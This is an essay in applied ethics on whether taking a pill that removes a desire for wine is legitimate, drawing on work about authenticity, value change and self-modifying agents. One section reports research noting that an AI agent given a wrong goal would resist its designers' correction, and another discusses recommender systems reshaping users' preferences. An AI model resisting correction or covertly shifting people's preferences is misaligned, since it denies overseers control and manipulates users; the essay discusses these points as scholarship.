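A craving isn't a very reliable sign, though, because it can outlast whatever caused it. Suppose the drinker started drinking wine every night six years ago, when her father was dying. She may now want it because it is evening and she is in the kitchen. Addictive desires can persist even for things a person thinks worthless, so we can't tell much about her present life from how strong her craving is.

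Even when something really is wrong, the craving prompts her to drink rather than look for the cause. If she spends the evening debating whether to open a bottle, she has less attention left for wondering why she is unhappy. Kahane makes a related point about the unhappy man, whose suffering may prevent him from dealing with the problems that caused it. A month without the craving could give the drinker some quiet evenings in which to think, though she might not use them that way. The lost-signal objection therefore gives her good reason to ask what the wine has been doing for her, but little reason to keep wanting it once she has asked.

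Some people know what is wrong with their situation but can't change it. Cesar Palacios-González and David Lawrence, in a reply to Kjaersgaard that Zohny also discusses, imagine a single mother who takes a dull job during an economic crisis because it is the only way to get healthcare for her children. She has decided to sacrifice her working life for her family, and they see no reason why she shouldn't take something that makes the work more enjoyable. Zohny thinks this is a fair point but asks whether she should have been in that position. If injustice limits her options, drugs like these could make people content with conditions they ought to be changing.

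Elliott (2011), in *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, has a similar concern about people who take stimulants to cope with "soul-deadening jobs", and he describes how the problem could get worse. If trainee surgeons on modafinil can manage two nights without sleep, hospitals may start to schedule two nights without sleep, and then every trainee will need the drug. Similarly, a firm whose long hours drive its staff to drink might offer them the "quit drinking" pill instead of shorter hours. That would be a good reason to object to the firm, but a weaker reason for any one employee to refuse the pill, because her refusal probably wouldn't shorten anyone's hours and she would still have a drinking problem.

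### A self to discover or a self to make

The objection about authenticity depends on an ideal that Elliott, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, traces to the late eighteenth century. Johann Gottfried Herder wrote that each person has a unique way of being human, which implies that someone who merely copies others misses the point of her own life. Elliott thinks this ideal still has a strong influence. He says that without it we couldn't see a dilemma in Gauguin's decision to leave his wife and children and paint in Tahiti.

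The ideal doesn't always count against drugs. The American footballer Ricky Williams had such severe social anxiety that he gave interviews with his helmet on. After he started taking the antidepressant Paxil, along with therapy, he said he could act like "the real Ricky Williams". Williams was a spokesman for the drug's manufacturer, but Elliott finds that people who have used all sorts of drugs and surgery also often describe a change in themselves as becoming who they really are.

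In *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, Erler (2013) contrasts two ways of understanding such claims. On a self-discovery view, part of a person is already her true self, and she is authentic when she expresses or preserves it. On a self-creation view, she is authentic when she shapes herself according to her own values and choices.

If the self-discovery view is correct, the drinker needs to know whether her wish for wine belongs to her true self. If it doesn't, the pill removes something foreign or superficial, but if it does, taking the pill could be a kind of self-betrayal, however carefully she chose it. *Better Brains, Better Selves?* (Dees, 2007) mentions the boozer Dean Martin pretended to be and suggests that this character's true self might be the half-drunk joker, not the sober bore. A woman who is warmest after a glass of wine may likewise wonder whether that is her true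 self.

The self-creation view makes the pill easier to accept, because the woman who takes it has decided what kind of evenings she wants and is using the pill to have them. Dees defends this view with the case of Sally, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, who feels that she is herself only when she takes Prozac. Even when she is off the drug, someone like Sally may well say that she wants to be the person she is on it, whereas a drunk who declares his love at midnight will take it back in the morning. Dees therefore thinks that Prozac threatens her authenticity no more than a religious conversion would.

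Neither view is satisfactory alone. The gay man in the previous section, who wanted to be rid of his attraction to a friend, could have planned the change carefully and still have betrayed something in himself. That is hard to explain by considering only his choices. Erler argues that self-creation accounts fail in some cases where we need the idea of a true self.

But people use the idea of a true self loosely. Elliott notes that the same patients may say a drug made them the person they used to be, always wanted to be, or were meant to be, which are different things. Some people have described the amputation of a healthy limb as a way to get in touch with the true self. Owens recalls a television programme about a man who felt that his healthy left leg was an encumbrance and wanted a surgeon to remove it. Another man with the same wish had destroyed his own leg with a shotgun and had no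 regrets. If the idea of a true self can be used to support that, it can be used to support almost anything, and Owens suspects that the true self is a superstition. Elliott, more mildly, thinks that we make ourselves as well as discover ourselves, with a good deal of help from family and friends, and that people who talk of authenticity are expressing an aspiration and shouldn't be taken to be literally describing what a drug does.

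A more modest version of the idea makes the true self a matter of degree and doesn't require a hidden core. A desire belongs to a person's true self to the extent that it supports her other desires, her memories and her relationships. If the drinker stopped loving her daughter, hardly any part of her life would make sense to her in the same way, whereas losing her desire for wine would change little beyond what she drinks at dinner. The same pill would change the wine buyer much more, since wine has given her a career, many of her friends and most of her stories. Erler's own account likewise connects the true self with narrative identity, which is roughly a person's sense of her life as a story.

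Either way, there is little support for objecting to all such pills. Erler concludes that people could in principle use drugs to change their moods and personalities in a fully authentic way, although he thinks authenticity can still be a good reason to object to particular uses. Dees would condemn a drug that makes people feel good whatever is happening to them, like soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The "quit drinking" pill seems to have the opposite effect, because the woman spends more of her evenings with a clear head.

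The science writer Ronald Bailey goes further in Reason's *The Pharmacy of the Future and You*, arguing that people who use Viagra or dye their hair aren't fakes and are often becoming more authentically who they believe themselves to be. He thinks demands for authenticity are just a way for other people to impose their ideas of one's proper place. That is a good answer to the friend who complains that the drinker is no fun any more. But her belief about who she is may be mistaken, or someone else may have imposed it on her.

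### If she could change everything else too

Owens's own worry about Credon isn't mainly about fit or authenticity. In his example, a customer goes to the "Pharmacy of the Future" to buy Credon, and the pharmacist asks whether she has considered Libermine. He then mentions Solox, which would make her happy without any partner. When she says that Solox would suit someone who liked to travel, and she doesn't, he replies that he also sells Wanderlust.

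Each time the customer gives a reason for choosing one drug, the pharmacist offers another that would remove the desire behind that reason. She can't choose by asking which drug would leave her happiest, because she would be equally happy with Credon or Libermine. Credon is much cheaper than the other two, but nobody with any self-respect would choose on price. Owens concludes that such complete control over her desires would leave her with no basis for choosing. This is a serious problem for the self-creation view, because a person needs some purposes to guide her in making herself.

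Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is human enhancement disenchanting?* (2013) replies that the customer isn't as helpless as Owens thinks. If she came in wanting to save her relationship, she can ignore the drugs that would end it. Similarly, a drug that created a tremendous desire for chocolate milk wouldn't confuse anyone who had no interest in having that desire. The blog also suggests that moral standards could still guide her even if drugs could alter every trait of her character.

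Owens's pharmacist could also offer to change her wish to save the relationship. But she doesn't have to doubt that wish merely because a drug could remove it. She would need some reason to want it gone. This reply is less convincing when her aims already conflict, because being offered another drug could then make a hard choice harder.

The drinker is in a much easier position. Suppose the doctor also offers her pills to stop her caring about her health and to make her prefer solitude to her husband's company. She came because her mornings and her marriage matter to her, and the one pill she asked for changes neither concern. Owens accepts that people alter their states of mind with coffee and alcohol every day without becoming disoriented. He thinks they can do this because they can't alter most of their other desires, such as the need to earn a living. A pill for one kind of decision leaves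 those other desires in place, though twenty such pills taken one after another might not.

### Which traits people will change with a pill

Psychologists have tested how far ordinary people share these worries. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits they considered less fundamental, such as the ability to concentrate.

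Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits from least to most fundamental, as people rated them, starting with reflexes and ending with kindness. Self-control is exactly in the middle, and motivation is fifteenth, between social comfort and mood. The list doesn't include cravings, but it suggests that people might find a pill for "self-control" less threatening than one that "changes your motivation". If so, the drinker might be more comfortable with a pill that strengthens her resolve than with one that removes her desire.

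People also became more interested in changing fundamental traits when an advertising tagline presented a drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it, and they no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. Elliott quotes a similar slogan from the makers of Paxil: "Relieve the anxiety; reveal the person." So a change in wording can overcome a reluctance that looks like a deep conviction about the self.

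Also, people who are reluctant to take a pill may still want to improve the trait it targets. Philosophy, et cetera (2009), a philosophy blog, objected to the claim that the study showed that few people want to improve their empathy. The study asked about taking drugs, and a man might refuse an empathy pill but still try hard to be more sympathetic to his brother.

Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova (2023), in *Prescription for Love*, compared using a drug to revive love with other ways of doing so. Participants read about a person who loved a long-term partner less than before and successfully revived the love with either a pill or psychological therapy. In the first experiment, 186 French and Peruvian students rated how morally justified the decision was from 1 to 7. The pill averaged 2.72 and therapy 3.62.

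The researchers then repeated the comparison with 693 people in the United States. They made clear that the partner had agreed, and they added a third version in which the person made ordinary efforts, such as spending more time with the partner. The main results on the seven-point scales were as follows.

| Average rating | Love pill | Therapy | Ordinary efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was morally justified | 4.38 | 4.93 | 5.85 |
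| The resulting love is authentic | 3.62 | 4.32 | 5.39 |
| I would make the same decision | 3.50 | 4.26 | 5.50 |

People also preferred therapy to the pill in a larger and quite different sample, although the effect was smaller, at 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.48. About 39 per cent would have banned the pill, but 27 per cent would have banned the therapy too.

Moral approval and perceived authenticity both fell more from ordinary efforts to therapy than from therapy to the pill. So a dislike of chemicals can't explain the whole pattern. Lantian and colleagues suggest that people may distrust any unusual method of engineering one's own feelings. If so, the drinker might meet some of the same disapproval for going to a hypnotist.

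In the second experiment, lower authenticity ratings statistically accounted for more of the moral gap between pill and therapy than did the expectation that the love would be weaker or wouldn't last. The first experiment found no significant effect of this kind. The second experiment can't show that doubts about authenticity cause disapproval, because participants who already disapproved of the pill may have called the love inauthentic for that reason.

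The love pill also differs from the drinking pill in two ways. A husband may reasonably mind if his wife loves him only because of a pill, since he wants her to love him for himself, but nobody has a similar complaint if a pill makes her indifferent to wine. The love pill also creates or strengthens a feeling, whereas the drinking pill removes one. People who object to the love pill might well accept the drinking pill, but finding out would take another experiment.

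### What such judgements can tell the drinker

As the earlier experiments on addiction suggested, people's views of who someone "really" is depend partly on their moral views. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* describes psychologists' concept of the true self as the deepest and most authentic part of a person's identity, and notes that people tend to think well of their own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported in 2014 that people's own values influence what they see as someone else's true self. A teetotaller and a wine merchant might therefore disagree about the drinker's true self simply because they disagree about whether drinking is bad.

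This makes authenticity a poor independent test of the pill. If people decide that a desire is foreign to her partly because they disapprove of it, they can't use its foreignness as a further reason to disapprove. The experiments don't prove that there is no true self, since one might exist even if people's judgments about it are biased. A majority in favour of the pill wouldn't make it legitimate either. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal but not whether they would take it themselves, so a person's willingness to take the pill is a poor guide to whether she thinks it is right.

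The findings are more useful to her as a warning about her own reactions. If she would refuse a pill described as a way to "change your desires" but accept the same pill described as a way to "let you be yourself", she is responding to the wording. She could ask her doctor to describe the pill both ways, then ask herself what she would miss if she stopped wanting wine.

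## Whether the way a motive changes makes the change legitimate

The drinker can ask how she would lose her desire, as well as what she would miss without it. Two women who wanted wine every evening might both lose the desire, one by taking the pill after talking to her doctor, and the other because members of a sect she had joined kept her awake and frightened for weeks. Even if the two women then felt exactly the same about wine, most people would say that something had gone wrong in the second case, and could say so without first deciding whether wine is good for anyone.

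Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one*, the first main essay in a series on value change, that people's values can really change and that growing up doesn't just reveal values they had all along. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to think that only a strong state can keep the peace. Ammann's larger concern is what AI systems might do to people's values, but the account of legitimacy in her next essay applies to anyone.

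Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures rather than whether its decisions are good. Voters who disagree about a tax can still agree that the government that passed it was fairly elected. Similarly, a teetotaller and a wine merchant might agree that the sect did something wrong. Ammann also looks at the process because when a person's values change, so do the standards they would use to judge the change, which makes it hard to say whether the new values are better.

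### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann compares three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who adores it and is so bored that he falls asleep. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention. Gradually the music starts to sound different, and eventually he loves it as much as his friend does.

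Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make all its members love the music, and Elsa comes to love it too.

Finley has no particular opinion of jazz, but a recommendation system keeps offering videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts all the time and reads books about it.

Ammann judges such changes by self-determination, the extent to which the person directs the change herself, and by whether she can slow, halt or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel does well on both criteria. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses. Ammann thinks Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but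 Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. Such systems can also be mildly addictive, which makes it harder for users to notice how much they are watching and to stop.

The examples leave some questions open because Elsa's case has several things wrong with it at once. The cult drugged her, manipulated her and made it hard for her to leave. The "quit drinking" pill shares only the use of a drug with her case, and the drinker takes the initiative, as Daniel does.

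Ammann's criteria also deliberately leave out the result of the change. The prison guard who wanted to lose his pity for the inmates could harden himself gradually, by his own choice, and remain free to stop at any time. The process would meet her criteria for legitimacy, but he still shouldn't do it.

### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

Daniel goes to concerts for the sake of the music, even though it bores him. Ammann explains this kind of effort using the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of aspiration.

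*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes an aspirant as someone trying to acquire a value that she only partly appreciates. She acts for what Callard calls a proleptic reason. According to the abstract of *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone who acts on such a reason knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. She understands one side of the reason now and will fully understand the other only later. For example, a woman who wants to love opera might promise herself a chocolate bar for sitting through to the end. The chocolate helps explain why she stays, but not why she is trying to love opera. Her only reason for trying is an inkling that opera is worth loving.

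Callard uses this idea to answer a paradox that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose Daniel's love of jazz follows from values he already has, for example because he wants to be closer to his friend and sees that liking jazz would help. Then he is only working out the consequences of what he already cared about, and his values haven't really changed. But if his love of jazz doesn't follow from anything he valued before, it must have come from luck or outside influence, so he didn't bring about the change himself.

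Endorsing the new value in advance doesn't solve his problem. Callard points out that a person may conclude from her other values that she ought to value something and still not value it. Judging that one ought to have a feeling doesn't even tend to produce it. The drinker, for example, has judged for years that she ought not to want wine, but she still wants it.

Callard's solution starts by separating two requirements. Continuity requires the old and new selves to be connected, so that the standards for one depend on the standards for the other. Novelty requires the new self to have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These conflict only if the old self has to set the standards for the new one, and Callard thinks that in aspiration the new self sets the standards for the old one. Daniel's early attempts at listening are good or bad by the standards of the jazz lover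 he is trying to become, and he tries to live up to that person without yet fully understanding him. His inkling, not his future self, causes him to go to the concert, but only the appreciation he later acquires can fully justify his going.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that this makes the aspirant too ignorant. If Daniel partly grasps what is good about jazz, he already has something to act on, and a proleptic reason replaces it with a placeholder for a reason he will have later. Wolfson also complains that the aspirants in Callard's examples never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value. Her music student, for example, respects music but takes no pleasure in it.

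That seems right about many people who come to love jazz. They hear a tune they like, look for more, and find that they like more of what they hear. This isn't very paradoxical. But it fits Daniel less well, because he was bored and kept going partly because his friend was enthusiastic. He also took a risk, since he could have sat through twenty concerts and still not enjoyed jazz.

### Is the drinker an aspirant?

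Callard calls it self-cultivation when someone joins a gym because she already values her health and hopes she will come to enjoy exercise. A resolution to give up smoking can work the same way. The drinker, too, wanted clear mornings and fewer quarrels with her husband before she had heard of the pill.

Callard also contrasts aspirants with patients. A patient may not know how to cure herself, but she knows that she wants a cure, so she can leave the rest to her doctor. An aspirant can't delegate her task, because it is to come to appreciate something for herself, and until she does, she can't be sure that she wants to. By this test, the drinker is a patient, so it doesn't matter that the pill won't improve her understanding of wine.

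The paradox isn't a problem for her either. Her new indifference to wine follows from what she already values, so she isn't creating a new self, but she wasn't trying to. Callard says the paradox doesn't show anything wrong with self-cultivation. Someone who decides after careful thought to stop smoking can judge better then than when he later craves a cigarette, so it makes sense for the earlier decision to bind him.

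Some drinkers want more than this. A woman who has drunk at every party since she was nineteen may suspect that there is a kind of sober company she has never known. She can't say what is good about it but wants to find out, which makes her an aspirant. The pill can't teach her this, but it might still help, since Callard thinks alcohol is one of the temptations that can draw aspirants away from what they are trying to do.

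A person can also aspire to like wine. Wolfson notes that Callard's aspirants include people learning to like beer or wine. If the drinker spent her twenties learning to tell one Rioja from another, her desire for wine is partly her own achievement, and the pill would suspend it for a month. That is a reason to hesitate before taking the pill, although people do give up things they worked hard to enjoy.

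### A pill or six months of practice

Suppose the drinker turns down the pill and tries to lose her desire by practice. She keeps no wine in the house, orders tonic at the pub, and takes an evening class on Tuesdays, which used to be her worst night. After six months, she passes up the champagne at a wedding without effort, just as she would have on the pill.

Both methods do well on Ammann's criterion of self-determination, because she chose each for her own reasons and nobody pushed her. Practice does better on the ability to change course. By March she might find that she is happy drinking only on Saturdays, and decide to leave it at that. The pill acts quickly, and once she has swallowed it she can't settle for half the effect. Practice may also teach her that she drank mostly because she was bored, or that she finds one of her friends dull without wine.

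But being able to stop can also work against someone who has trouble keeping going. Six months gives the drinker about 180 evenings on which she could give up, and she will be most tempted at seven o'clock, when she wants wine. Ammann's criterion is whether a person can halt the change if she chooses to. Because the drinker's choices depend on the time of day, this criterion doesn't determine whether giving up at seven would be a correction or a loss of control. A method that gave her fewer chances to turn back might leave her more in control of her life.

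Practice doesn't always work through understanding, either. If the drinker walks home by a different street until she no longer thinks about the wine shop, she learns no more about wine than she would by taking the pill. A slow change also isn't always easier to control. Finley's took weeks and may have been hard to notice because it was so slow, whereas the drinker would almost certainly notice taking a pill.

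Practice can also go wrong through value collapse, an idea from the philosopher Nguyen that Ammann draws on elsewhere in her series. When people adopt a precise measure of something they care about, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades, for example, may neglect their curiosity. The drinker might count her dry days on her phone and reach 180 without noticing that she has stopped seeing her friends. She could have changed course at any time, but she didn't realise she needed to.

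If both methods leave her equally indifferent to wine, the case for practice has to rest on what else she gains from it, such as learning other ways to spend her evenings. This can be a good reason to prefer practice if she has plenty of time and a fair chance of succeeding. But it doesn't make the pill illegitimate, just as it isn't wrong to take a taxi because walking is good exercise. If she has already tried practice four times and her liver is failing, she has little reason to try it again before taking the pill. She could also take the pill and still go to the evening class.

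### Antidepressants and unpleasant surprises

Knowing that a chemical changed someone's values isn't enough to tell whether the change was legitimate. One reader of Ammann's essay considered a simple test, on which a change of values is illegitimate if something physically gets inside a person's head and rearranges it. An iron rod through the skull and heroin would both count, and presumably so would the "quit drinking" pill. But the reader saw that antidepressants would count too, and it is hard to believe that people who take them for depression are doing something illegitimate.

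Perhaps legitimacy depends on whether the person takes the drug voluntarily. The same reader then imagined someone who takes an antidepressant that gives him schizophrenia, though it usually relieves depression or at worst does nothing. He took the drug voluntarily without choosing that effect, so self-determination seems to require a reasonable idea of what one is choosing. The drinker has this by stipulation, but someone taking a real drug would know less.

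Still, legitimacy can't require a person to know everything in advance. Daniel didn't know what it would be like to love jazz, and nobody knows exactly what having a child will be like, which is why philosophers call parenthood a transformative experience. But Daniel finds out gradually and can stop if he doesn't like what is happening, while the unlucky patient finds out when it is too late. This suggests combining Ammann's criteria so that the less a person can foresee about a change, the more important it is that she can turn back.

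The reader's next case is more awkward, because the person knows what he is agreeing to. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. He can stop after any pill, but each one makes him slightly more willing to take the next. He could sign a contract that limits what his later self may do, but his later self might object to it, and the reader doesn't know whether that arrangement would be legitimate.

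Being able to stop a change isn't worth much if the change removes the wish to stop it. The drinking pill looks safer in this respect, because losing interest in wine shouldn't make her any more eager to lose interest in her husband.

The reader thought we can tolerate a wide range of values but should reject changes that go beyond that range. Legitimacy then no longer depends only on the process of change. This view explains what is wrong with Gandhi's pills more directly than Ammann's criteria do, but somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Someone in the discussion replied that this is very hard, and that common sense about values has changed dramatically over the centuries.

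Ammann says that self-determination can't explain everything about legitimacy, and she wants to test her account on parenting and education. These look like difficult cases because a small child doesn't choose to learn to share her toys and can't stop the lessons, but few people think her parents are doing anything illegitimate.

### The hanging bridge

Another reader objected to the requirement that a person be able to change course. Some changes of values may be like crossing a hanging bridge that is safe only if you keep walking. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable, even though the person can't stop halfway, if she approves of it now and would still approve if she knew more.

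Suppose the anti-drinking pill were instead a course of ten tablets taken over ten days, and stopping on the fifth day would leave her with a worse craving than she had before. She would have good reason to commit herself to finishing the course, perhaps by asking her husband to hold her to it.

Ammann saw the appeal of the objection and agreed that people may sometimes be better off committing themselves to a change for a certain time. But she was wary of relying on what a better-informed self would approve of. There might be several such selves who disagree, as there seemed to be for the woman who drinks two glasses a night, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out what they would accept.

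She also admits that her criterion would rule out some good changes. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for each person. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning the criterion would risk much worse outcomes.

This is a good argument for a general rule, especially when someone else controls the change. The cult could tell Elsa that she is halfway across a bridge and that her doubts are the most dangerous part of the crossing. If she believed this, she would stop listening to the doubts that might have led her to leave.

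The paper's argument is less persuasive about the ten tablets. The drinker can read about the risks, talk to people who have finished the course, and wait a week before she starts. We don't think surgery is illegitimate just because a patient under anaesthetic can't call it off. If the drinker has good evidence that the course is short and its outcome is safe, it may be enough that she could decide freely whether to start.

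### Preferences about how one's preferences change

People also care about how they change. The drinker might want to lose her desire for wine, but without taking a drug. Another woman might be happy to take the pill and regard six months of practice as a waste of effort. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such preferences "preference-change preferences". They differ from second-order desires, which are about what a person wants, not how she comes to want it.

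Franklin and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that change people's tastes while trying to learn them. They cite Colburn's argument that hidden influences interfere with a person's autonomy because she can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preferences. His account rules out manipulation and addiction induced by others, but allows people to learn and to shape their own characters deliberately. The pill seems acceptable on this account, since the drinker knows why she has stopped wanting wine.

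In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that knowing what caused a change isn't enough to judge it, because one person may welcome a change that another would resent. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. He might be grateful to a recommendation system that changed his taste. Likewise, if Finley had been hoping to discover a new kind of music and was happy to let the system choose it, the change would look more like Daniel's.

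Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences could ask for permission first. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The drinker's doctor can likewise tell her what the pill will do and ask whether she is comfortable being changed in that way.

These preferences matter more when one person wants to change another than when someone is deciding for herself. If the drinker has told her husband that she wants to quit without drugs, he would wrong her by putting the pill in her tea, even though she wants the result. But Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one, and the same seems true of preferences about methods. If she is deciding for herself and has a mild dislike of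 pills but a strong wish to save her liver, she should probably take the pill. She might also ask why she dislikes taking it. If the reason is that she thinks quitting counts only when it hurts, she may not want to defend that view once she states it.

Other people can influence these preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommendation system might first change what its users want to want, and then change their tastes with their permission. Similarly, after a year in the cult, Elsa may sincerely say that she approves of its methods and would choose them again. To decide how much weight to give her approval, we would have to ask how she came to approve and whether that process was legitimate.

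The preferences she had before she met the cult are probably not the only ones that should count. Suppose a man dreaded the thought of fatherhood changing him, and now has a daughter he adores. He would likely disagree that only his earlier preferences count.

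## Which self's desires should decide: the one before the pill or the one after

The man who dreaded fatherhood would have advised himself not to have a child, but now he adores his daughter and is glad he had her. Someone could likewise oppose a change of motive before taking a pill and favour it afterwards. One way to settle this disagreement is the present-aims standard, on which we judge the change only by the aims a person has before it, however pleased she would be with it later.

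### Why Gandhi refuses

In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, the forum writer erratio (2010) imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he can see that he might kill them after taking it. He isn't refusing to avoid guilt, since the pill would let him kill someone and feel perfectly content.

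This doesn't mean that he should always refuse. The post also asks whether other people could rightly force the pill on Gandhi if a serial killer were hiding under his bed, or if only he could kill a researcher about to cause a catastrophe. Whether Gandhi himself should want the pill in such cases depends on his aim. If he wants as few people as possible to die by violence, killing one man to save millions might serve that aim, although he would also have to consider whom he might kill next. If he wants never to kill anyone himself, he should still refuse. One reader objected that almost any means can look justified when the stakes are this high, and asked what Gandhi was supposed to do with himself after the killing.

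### Three ways to judge a change in oneself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of Gandhi's reasoning for artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. They represent an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent acts on the world and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for it to work out the value of an action:

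Hedonistic agent: Q = E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]

Ignorant agent: Q = E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]

Realistic agent: Q = E′[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]

Q is the value of an action at the present time t, and hₖ is everything that has happened up to a later time k. The sum runs over all times from t onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later ones. uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have by the later time. E is an average over what might happen, assuming the agent will go on choosing as it does now. E′ is the same average without that assumption, so it accounts for how a change of goals would alter the agent's choices.

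Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command, because it evaluates the future using the utility function it will have then. It then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. It gets this total whether it wins or loses, so it no longer has any reason to win at chess.

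The ignorant agent judges by its present utility function but doesn't realise that changing that function would affect how it plays. It sees no difference between typing the command and leaving it alone, so it might type it and ruin its play by accident. The realistic agent also judges by its present function, but it foresees that typing the command would make it play badly. Its present function gives bad chess little value, so it leaves the command alone.

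The theorem is that a realistic agent that starts by choosing optimally will only adopt new ways of choosing that do equally well by its original utility function. Switching to one that would do worse in some situation that might arise would lower its expected utility, so it wouldn't switch. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as one that lets it calculate faster. Gandhi reasons like this agent when he foresees what he would do after taking the pill and judges it by what he cares about now.

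### Why the drinker can accept

The theorem does not count against the drinking pill, even though the pill also changes what a person wants. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents always do what is best by their own utility function, so they have nothing to gain from different motives. The drinker can gain from them because she expects to act against her own aims.

Suppose that in the morning she values a sober evening at 6 and an evening with wine at 4. (The numbers are invented.) Without the pill, she expects to drink on 25 of the next 30 evenings, so the month is worth 25 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 130. With the pill, it is worth 30 × 6 = 180. The pill is a good idea by the aims she has before she takes it, because it would stop her acting against them. It differs in this way from Gandhi's pill, which would make him act against his present aims.

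The other two kinds of agent also have human counterparts. An ignorant drinker assumes she will keep every resolution she makes, so she values the month at 180 with or without the pill and sees no need for it. A hedonistic drinker wants whichever pill would leave her most pleased with her life, so one that made her enjoy hangovers might suit her as well as the "Quit Drinking" pill.

The utility functions in the theorem don't depend on whether the agent has altered itself, but some drinkers would rather quit without a drug. By these numbers, a woman with that preference should still take the pill unless her dislike of it outweighs the gain of 50.

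It also isn't obvious which of her aims are the present ones, since they change between morning and evening. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes such a temptation. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. Some drinkers are in the same position. At six o'clock, such a woman prefers one glass of wine to none, and none to three. After the first glass, she most wants three. The next morning, she again thinks one would have been best.

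If she foresees all this at six, she will have no wine, because she knows that one glass will lead to three. She avoids the worst outcome but doesn't get the best one. She could get closer to it by asking her husband to lock the bottle away after the first glass, though she might lose some dignity. Or she could resolve to have one glass and stick to it. But Pettigrew worries that if rational people always kept to the plan that suited them when they made it, they could never act on a new preference.

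The standard pill would give this woman only her second choice, an evening without wine. A pill that removed just the wish for a second glass would suit her better.

Pettigrew notes that people readily side with the earlier self in cases of temptation, perhaps because the new preference soon passes. They are less sure when the change is lasting, as when someone becomes a parent.

### The man who doesn't want to be cured

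The present-aims standard also protects bad aims. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. In what seems to be a similar case, erratio describes Charlie, a very depressed man who is certain that life is meaningless and will never get better. He refuses a pill that could cure him permanently without side effects, because he thinks it would give him the delusion that everything is fine.

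Gandhi and Charlie give the same kind of reason, yet most people think Gandhi is right and Charlie is wrong. This is partly because Charlie may be mistaken about the facts. He predicts that his life won't improve, but if the pill would let him enjoy his friends and his work again, his life would improve, and he wouldn't be deluded in thinking so. We can point this out under the present-aims standard, because it holds that he should do what would actually serve his aims, which may differ from what he thinks would.

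Charlie may also have aims he has overlooked. A reader replied that whether he can be persuaded depends on what he values besides not being deluded. If he loves his family, for instance, and his depression is hurting them, he already has a reason to take the pill.

But suppose Charlie isn't mistaken about anything and cares only about avoiding false beliefs. Another reader thought Gandhi was a poor comparison because he has strong aims that concern the world outside him, and Charlie doesn't. That does seem to be the difference, as Gandhi's refusal protects other people's lives and Charlie's protects almost nothing. To say so, however, we have to judge that Gandhi's aims are worth more than Charlie's, and the present-aims standard gives us no basis for that judgement. Even if we made it, it wouldn't follow that anyone may force the cure on Charlie.

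### Could we tell what matters by what we would edit out?

*Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, the post about hay fever mentioned earlier, proposes using such refusals to test what is morally important. Gandhi won't give up caring about murder, but people with hay fever would gladly stop caring about pollen. Perhaps, then, anything we would willingly stop caring about has no moral significance. The post compares this to engineers whose computers alert them at night when something fails. The engineers remove false alarms because they want to sleep, but they keep the true ones. If the test works, the drinker's willingness to take the pill shows that her wish for wine is like a false alarm and has no moral significance.

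The test clearly fails in some cases, though. The prison guard in the first section would happily lose his pity for the inmates, but their suffering still matters, and his willingness shows only that he doesn't care enough about it. The test also fails in the other direction. A reader of *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* said he wouldn't dare change a lot of things about himself, simply because he might break something else.

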